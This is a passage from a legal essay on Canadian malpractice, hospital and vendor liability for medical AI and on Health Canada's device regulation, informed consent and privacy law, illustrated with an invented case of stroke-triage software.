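Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that requires both machine learning and meaningful review by a physician. Overruling the machine would not be negligent in itself, but the physician would have to justify it like any other medical decision. "Meaningful" is vague, and they would let courts define it case by case. The standard would also be expensive, since hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctors, and some patients might no longer be able to afford care. Froomkin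 and colleagues call it the "least-worst solution" and compare it to aviation, where the law still requires a pilot in the cockpit of a plane that can largely fly itself.

This is an odd position for Kerr, because he and Millar argued in 2016 that a doctor who overrules a better machine and turns out to be right is merely lucky. The 2019 article keeps much of that argument, saying that most doctors arguably should, as a matter of ethics, rely on the better machine even when they prefer their own diagnosis. A footnote adds that a doctor who believes the machine is wrong has a duty to step in, though in practice that belief would be hard to distinguish from a preference for one's own diagnosis.

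Millar and Kerr asked what was best for the doctor's current patient, and the new element is the interest of future patients. Every time a doctor corrects the machine, even by luck, she adds a case from which later systems can learn. A mistaken override harms someone and adds nothing useful to the machine's training. If Watson were right in nine of every ten disagreements, a physician who always overruled it would deprive nine patients of a correct diagnosis for each one she rescued. Mandatory review is therefore worthwhile only if doctors overrule the machine rarely and well, and experiments with dermatologists and radiologists give mixed evidence that they can.

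### How much of this applies in Canada

The claim that courts will require physicians to use the machine is weaker in Canada. It relies on American courts having moved away from custom as a defence. Froomkin and colleagues accept that in states that kept this defence, the legal pressure to use the machine would be weaker until it was in common use in the specialty. *Ter Neuzen* puts Canada in much the same position. Kerr does not mention this difference in his notes for the senators.

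A patient could invoke the exception for obvious precautions, which the court illustrates in another excerpt from Alexi with "obvious existing alternatives which any reasonable person would utilize". A lawyer might argue that a cheap system with a 90% success rate is such an alternative. But whether that rate holds for a particular patient with an unusual leukemia is the sort of technical question that Justice Sopinka kept away from juries. A Canadian duty to use AI would more likely arise only after most specialists had adopted it, and it would then be just as strong.

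Job losses and monoculture don't depend on lawsuits, however. Froomkin and colleagues expect cost-cutting to encourage both, and public insurers also want to save money. Froomkin and colleagues also suggest that a single-payer system like Canada's could decide centrally when AI may replace doctors, through an administrative order or a national payment rule. Canada would then have less need to fix the problem through malpractice law.

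### Better on average is not enough

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that better statistics cannot create a duty to use AI or to follow it. She writes about English law, where a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the doctor's conduct and that opinion is logically defensible. This is close to the Canadian test, so her argument applies to Canada more easily than the American one does.

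She argues that negligence law focuses on the particular patient. A system that performs very well on average may do badly for a racial minority, for people with rare conditions, or for anyone who differs from the patients in its training data. Doctors usually cannot tell, because the approval process for AI devices gives them less assurance than the one for drugs.

Berz would expect doctors to use a tool only if regulators have approved it and a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it. The tool must also pass a two-stage transparency test. Before a hospital adopts it, doctors need to know its purpose, where its data came from and its limitations. Once it is in use, they must be able to understand each output in clinical terms. A cancer risk score, for instance, could come with the patient features that produced it, a margin of uncertainty, and a warning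 if the patient is unlike those in the training data.

If a tool meets these conditions, a doctor who doesn't use it has to explain why, and "mere unease" is not enough. A doctor also needs a clinical reason to depart from its advice, but may be negligent in following it blindly when other signs contradict it. Berz advises doctors to record how they weighed the output, because a court may hold missing records against them.

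The physician in Kerr's example had no duty under Berz's test to follow Watson, because even its builders often could not explain its answers. If Watson were officially endorsed and produced explanations for its answers, she would need a better reason than intuition to reject them.

Berz says a patient would have to show that the AI was better than the particular doctor, not just the average one. This argument is weak because negligence law measures doctors against a reasonable doctor, as she herself explains, and makes no allowance for one who is worse than that.

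Her demand for explanations could also keep useful machines out of hospitals, a drawback that Millar and Kerr foresaw. This would be easier to accept if explanations reliably helped doctors catch errors, but Berz acknowledges that they can overwhelm doctors instead.

### Doctors, machines and both together

The accuracy figures in the 2019 article are now out of date. In one of the studies it cites, from 2018, a system found 95% of melanomas, while 58 dermatologists found 86.6%. Berz cites broader comparisons from 2025, including a Max Planck study that analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, and groups that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone, because people and machines made different mistakes.

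Microsoft reported a larger gap, with its diagnostic system reaching up to 85% accuracy on case studies where experienced physicians scored less than a quarter as high. Estimates of diagnostic error in the 2019 article range from 5% to 20% of ordinary encounters with a physician, so Microsoft's test was much harder than everyday practice, where the gap may be far smaller. Berz also cites a 2025 study in which machine learning models of a kind that hospitals use missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

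The Max Planck result matters most for the legal argument. Froomkin and colleagues say that if a doctor and a machine together do better than the machine alone, courts will eventually require both without any reform, unless the cost is prohibitive. If the result holds for real patients, it postpones the monoculture they feared. But a group can pool separate diagnoses, whereas a single doctor has to weigh the machine's answer against her own, and the radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied did that badly.

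As of July 2025, Canadian courts had issued no landmark ruling on who is liable when AI contributes to malpractice, according to *AI in clinical decision-making* (Hendry, 2025), an article produced in partnership with a personal injury law firm. Jan Marin, a lawyer at the firm, thought patients might soon sue physicians for not relying on AI, especially where its use had become standard practice. She expected claims to name hospitals and AI vendors as well as physicians.

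## Hospitals, manufacturers and patients

A patient harmed by a machine will often want to sue the hospital, which chose the machine and can afford to pay. Kerr, Millar and Corriveau ask whether a robot could count as the hospital's employee, because the hospital might then be vicariously liable. The question matters most when a machine makes a mistake and no person was careless.

In an invented case, a 50-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden dizziness and slurred speech. A nurse enters her symptoms into triage software, which ranks patients by urgency and puts her near the bottom of the list. Five hours later a doctor finds that she has had a stroke. Clot-dissolving drugs work only in the first few hours, so it is too late to use them, and she never walks unaided again.

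### A robot on the payroll

If the nurse noticed the slurred speech and accepted the low ranking anyway, the hospital may be liable for her negligence. Williams and Kuziemsky, in *Institutional Liability in the E-Health Era*, list nurses, residents and imaging technicians among the people for whom Canadian hospitals are vicariously liable. But if she entered everything correctly and had good reason to trust the software, no employee was careless. The software cannot commit a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) because it is not a legal person.

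English law has the same obstacle. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group of judges and lawyers, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. It concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system itself, though an employer can be liable for staff who misuse one (SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*). The statement does not bind Canadian courts, but they would start from the same premise.

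Calling a robot an employee would be a legal fiction, a device for which Kerr had some sympathy. In his 2018 essay he wrote that robots are not persons, but that treating them as if they had legal attributes for a limited purpose might help until lawmakers passed proper reforms. He borrowed Balkin's example that a court might treat art made by an AI as a "work made for hire" so that nobody has to rewrite copyright law. He had much less sympathy for a European Parliament report that proposed making robots "electronic persons", and attributed that proposal to the agentic shift. Zapušek (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Confidentiality of Data*, suggested new rules for the employment relationship to cover harm by robot doctors.

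Huberman (2021) develops this idea in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. When nobody could have foreseen a learning machine's error, the error looks like a natural event in legal terms, and the victim bears the loss. Huberman would treat such a machine as an agent but not as a legal person. Whoever deployed it would be liable for wrongful harm it caused in the course of its deployment, much as an employer is liable for a nurse on shift.

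Someone would still have to decide when a machine's conduct was wrongful. The obvious comparison is with a careful triage nurse. If she would have sent the woman with slurred speech straight to a doctor, the hospital pays damages. That comparison works for the stroke case, but less well for software that misses fewer strokes than nurses do overall while making a few errors that no nurse would make. A hospital that installed such software could reduce the total harm and still face more lawsuits.

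### Doctors who are not employees

Most physicians in Canadian hospitals are independent contractors. Patients choose them, usually pay them through medicare, and can dismiss them, while the hospital only grants them the privilege of using its staff and equipment. So a hospital is generally not vicariously liable for their negligence.

The leading case is *Yepremian v. Scarborough General Hospital*, in which an internist failed to diagnose a patient's diabetes. The trial judge held the hospital liable because patients expect competent care from the hospital itself. In 1980 the Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed. Justice Arnup accepted that the family could expect a large public hospital to provide whatever a seriously ill patient needed, but not that it would pay for every negligent doctor on its staff. He thought any such change was for the legislature to make. Justice Houlden dissented,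 arguing that patients come to a hospital for medical care and that it cannot escape liability by delegating that care. Williams and Kuziemsky report that most courts have followed the majority.

This makes it awkward to treat a machine as the hospital's employee. Doing so would give the patient back a claim she used to have if triage software replaced a nurse, but if a machine replaced a contracted radiologist, the hospital would become liable for errors of a kind it had not been liable for before. *Tort Law and AI* (2024), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort law should be "tech-impartial". It should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that carries the same risk as the old one, and victims should not lose rights when an employer switches. In the radiologist's case, treating the machine as an employee would add to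 the hospital's liability, but without that treatment the patient would lose a claim if nobody took the radiologist's place as a defendant.

Machines may also weaken the reasons for calling doctors independent. Courts look mainly at pay and control, and hospitals already constrain doctors through policies and procedures more than they once did. A hospital that orders its specialists to follow a diagnostic system, as the hospital in Kerr's leukemia example wanted to, controls judgements the specialists were supposed to make themselves.

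### Instructing and supervising

A hospital's direct duties avoid the problem of personhood, because the patient's claim is about the hospital's own conduct and doesn't require showing that the robot did wrong. Kerr and his co-authors stress the duty to instruct and supervise, which Canadian cases partly define. Courts have long required hospitals to choose competent staff and maintain their equipment, and *Braun Estate v. Vaughan* added a duty to have a policy for reviewing test results.

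*Granger v. Ottawa General Hospital* is similar to the stroke case. During a delivery, a monitor showed that the baby's heart was slowing, but an inexperienced nurse did not report it, and the baby suffered brain damage. The court held the hospital liable because it was responsible for safe systems, adequate facilities and competent personnel. The monitor's warning was correct, but triage software may be wrong, so the hospital has to teach nurses when to distrust it as well as how to read it.

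The stroke patient's lawyer would therefore ask whether the hospital had tried the software on its own patients, told nurses which symptoms should override a low ranking, checked on people in the waiting room and counted missed strokes. If it had done none of this, she would have a strong claim under existing law, provided that earlier treatment would probably have prevented her disability. She would probably lose if the hospital had done all of these things. In *Wild v. Salvation Army Maternity Hospital*, the court found no fault in a hospital's systems after an expert testified that its policies were comprehensive and followed national guidelines.

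Williams and Kuziemsky consider the existing law inadequate. Hospitals and governments choose, install and maintain clinical software, and practitioners have little control over it, yet courts still treat hospitals largely as places where doctors happen to work. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues are more satisfied with the law, but the doctor in their example, Dr. Knapp, was careless. The law deals worst with cases in which both the nurse and the hospital took care.

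### Paying without fault

A legislature could fill that gap. *Tort Law and AI* proposes a form of statutory vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings, so that a business that replaces employees with software remains liable for the work. The stroke patient could then claim from the hospital without showing that anyone there was careless. Canadian legislators would have to decide whether a publicly funded hospital counts as a commercial setting, and whether the patient must still show that the software did worse than a competent nurse.

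Frank Pasquale, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, would put more of the burden on the vendor. In Brookings' *When medical robots fail*, he distinguishes machines that replace physicians from machines that assist them. If a prescribing program warns a doctor that two drugs may interact and the doctor can ignore it, he would require a patient to prove negligence by the doctor or the vendor. If the program blocks the prescription, the doctor cannot override it, and the patient needed both drugs, he would hold the vendor and developer strictly liable, meaning without proof of negligence. He adds that the hospital that bought the program could be liable too. He wants vendors to keep improving their products and to hesitate before automating work that still needs human expertise, and he would let legislatures cap the damages.

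Pasquale's rule concerns physicians, but suppose it extends to triage. If the software fixed the woman's place in the queue and nobody could move her, the vendor would pay. If the nurse could have moved her up, the patient would again have to prove negligence. Vendors could avoid this liability by adding a button for the nurse to confirm each ranking, but after thirty patients she would be pressing it without looking. A court applying the rule could use the test from Janhonen and colleagues and ask whether she had time to assess the ranking.

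Huberman argues that common law strict liability covers unusually dangerous things, such as explosives and wild animals, and that a machine safer than the people it replaces does not belong with them. Pasquale's argument is about incentives, so it does not depend on the machine being unusually dangerous. But if the software misses fewer strokes than nurses do, strict liability would make the safer option more expensive for a hospital, unless the law applied strict liability to nurses' mistakes too.

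Quebec already has strict liability for unsafe products. A patient there need only show that the product lacked "the safety which a person is normally entitled to expect", while elsewhere in Canada the patient must prove that the manufacturer was negligent. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues doubt that this will help many victims of a wrong diagnosis, because diagnostic software is known to make some errors, and a known limitation is not a defect. A patient in Montreal would have a good claim against the maker of the triage program if it lost the nurse's entry about slurred speech, but probably not if it took the entry into account and still ranked her wrongly. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues also doubt that a manufacturer could escape liability with a general warning that the tool is imperfect.

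### What Health Canada licenses

Canadian authorities have already punished someone for letting a machine do a professional's job. Bruce Bergez, an optician in Hamilton, Ontario, ran a chain of shops that offered free eye tests on a machine that measured customers' vision and generated prescriptions for glasses. The College of Optometrists pursued him, and he received a record fine and spent time in jail, according to Canadian Lawyer's *As AI expands in health care*. Such cases are about who may practise. Health Canada, the federal health department, is responsible for judging whether the machine is any good, so Kerr, Millar and Corriveau also deal with robots and AI as medical devices.

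The legal definition of a device includes software intended for diagnosis or treatment. Lawyers at Gowling WLG write in Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) that Health Canada sorts devices into four risk classes, from I to IV, and that most AI devices fall in the upper three. The rules usually don't cover purely administrative programs, so a program that books beds would not need a licence. One that ranks patients by their symptoms probably would, because it informs a diagnosis. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective, and must provide more evidence for the higher classes.

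Licensing suits a device that stays the same, such as a scalpel, better than software that is repeatedly retrained. A manufacturer that wants to make a "significant change" to a Class III or IV device must apply to amend its licence. It can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make. Once Health Canada authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without amending the licence. Health Canada set out its expectations in *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025), after a draft in 2023. A plan might cover retraining the triage program on new stroke cases, but it can't cover behaviour that nobody anticipated, which was Kerr's worry about Watson.

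The rules became stricter on January 1, 2026. Under section 36 of the Government of Canada's *Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), the Minister of Health can now attach conditions to a device licence at any time, after considering uncertainties about benefits and risks. The change extended this power beyond testing requirements, as Pharma in Brief's *Agile licensing, risk, biologics and more* (2025) explains, but the minister must consider whether a less burdensome measure would do. A manufacturer might have to run further studies or collect data on patients under-represented in earlier ones.

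Health Canada also published five new or revised guidance documents in March and April. According to NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published* (2026), more software updates, including some security fixes, may now count as significant changes. The guidance is not legally binding in itself, unlike conditions on a licence. Further amendments, on importing and distributing devices, take effect on December 14, 2026 (Torys' *Canada’s amended Medical Devices Regulations* (2026)).

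None of this necessarily applies to a program that a hospital writes for itself. The legal scholar Michael Da Silva pointed out in Canadian Lawyer that the device rules cover sale and import, so AI built in-house can fall outside them. The stroke patient would then have no outside review to rely on, although the hospital could hardly blame a vendor for triage software it built itself. Da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, add that monitoring devices after approval could keep learning systems safe, but only if the regulator has enough money and expertise. The new powers make the regulator's resources a more pressing concern because they produce data that someone at Health Canada has to read.

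Hospitals supply some of that data. Since 2019 they have had to report a serious incident to Health Canada within 30 days if it involves a device that failed or became less effective. But if software is known to miss a few strokes, hospital staff may not see a missed stroke as a failure and so may not report it.

Bias is especially hard for a patient to detect. Suppose the triage program misses strokes more often in women than in men. A female patient and her lawyer would know only her own ranking. She could complain to a human rights tribunal, but she would first need a reason to suspect discrimination. A regulator can demand comparisons between groups of patients before anyone is hurt. The law firm BLG (2025) explains that manufacturers must now disclose their use of machine learning and give evidence of safety and effectiveness across diverse populations, taking account of sex, gender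 and demographic differences. The trade body RAPS reported that Health Canada also sets conditions on some higher-risk devices to check that the data they collect apply to the wider Canadian population.

### Telling the patient

Canadian law on informed consent comes largely from *Reibl v. Hughes*. John Reibl, who was 44, agreed to surgery on an artery in his neck and had a massive stroke during or just after it. The surgeon had operated competently but had not properly explained that the operation itself carried this risk. Reibl was about a year and a half from qualifying for a full pension and said he would have waited if he had known. In 1980 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a doctor must disclose the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know about. To win damages, the patient must also show that such a person would have refused or postponed the treatment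 if properly informed.

The test was written for the risks of treatment, and it covers a machine's role only when that role affects those risks. A reasonable patient could well want to know that a surgeon is new to a robot, or that a diagnostic system does badly on similar patients. It is harder to argue that a doctor must mention every program that contributed to her advice, since she need not list the textbooks she consulted. Even if she should have mentioned the software, the second half of the test requires proof that a reasonable patient would have refused it, which is harder to show the better the machine's record is. *Reibl* also doesn't help the woman in the emergency department, because nobody offered her a treatment to refuse.

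Legislation may do more. Quebec's privacy and health information laws require organizations to tell people about automated decisions, disclose the main factors behind those decisions, and let people ask for human review. A Montreal patient whom software had put at the back of the queue might use those rights to find out why, though probably not during an emergency such as a stroke. An act Ontario passed in 2024 lets the government require hospitals, by regulation, to disclose their use of AI and, in some circumstances, to have a person oversee it.

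### The data behind the machine

In his summary of the 2017 chapter, Kerr says that security standards and data protection and privacy laws will have to adapt to keep patients safe. A company that trains diagnostic software on Canadian records still has to comply with several of these laws. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act applies to commercial uses of personal information, while provincial statutes cover hospitals and other health providers. The usual requirements for consent, security and using no more data than necessary apply to training a model as well as to using it on patients. Alberta and Quebec also require privacy impact assessments under their health information laws. In *AI and Health Law*, Régis and Flood (2021) call the combination of safety and privacy laws a "patchwork".

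Federal reform has mostly stalled. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems across the economy, died in Parliament in January 2025. So did a bill that would have made health record systems compatible and barred vendors from blocking data exchange. The government said in 2025 that it would not revive the AI act and planned to update federal privacy law instead.

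Chambers counts at least 14 major cyberattacks on Canadian hospitals, laboratories and health networks between 2015 and 2023. Pooling records in one place for training would give attackers a bigger target. But a developer who cannot assemble records from across Canada may train software on a narrower group of patients, or on foreign ones, and the software may then work badly for the people left out.
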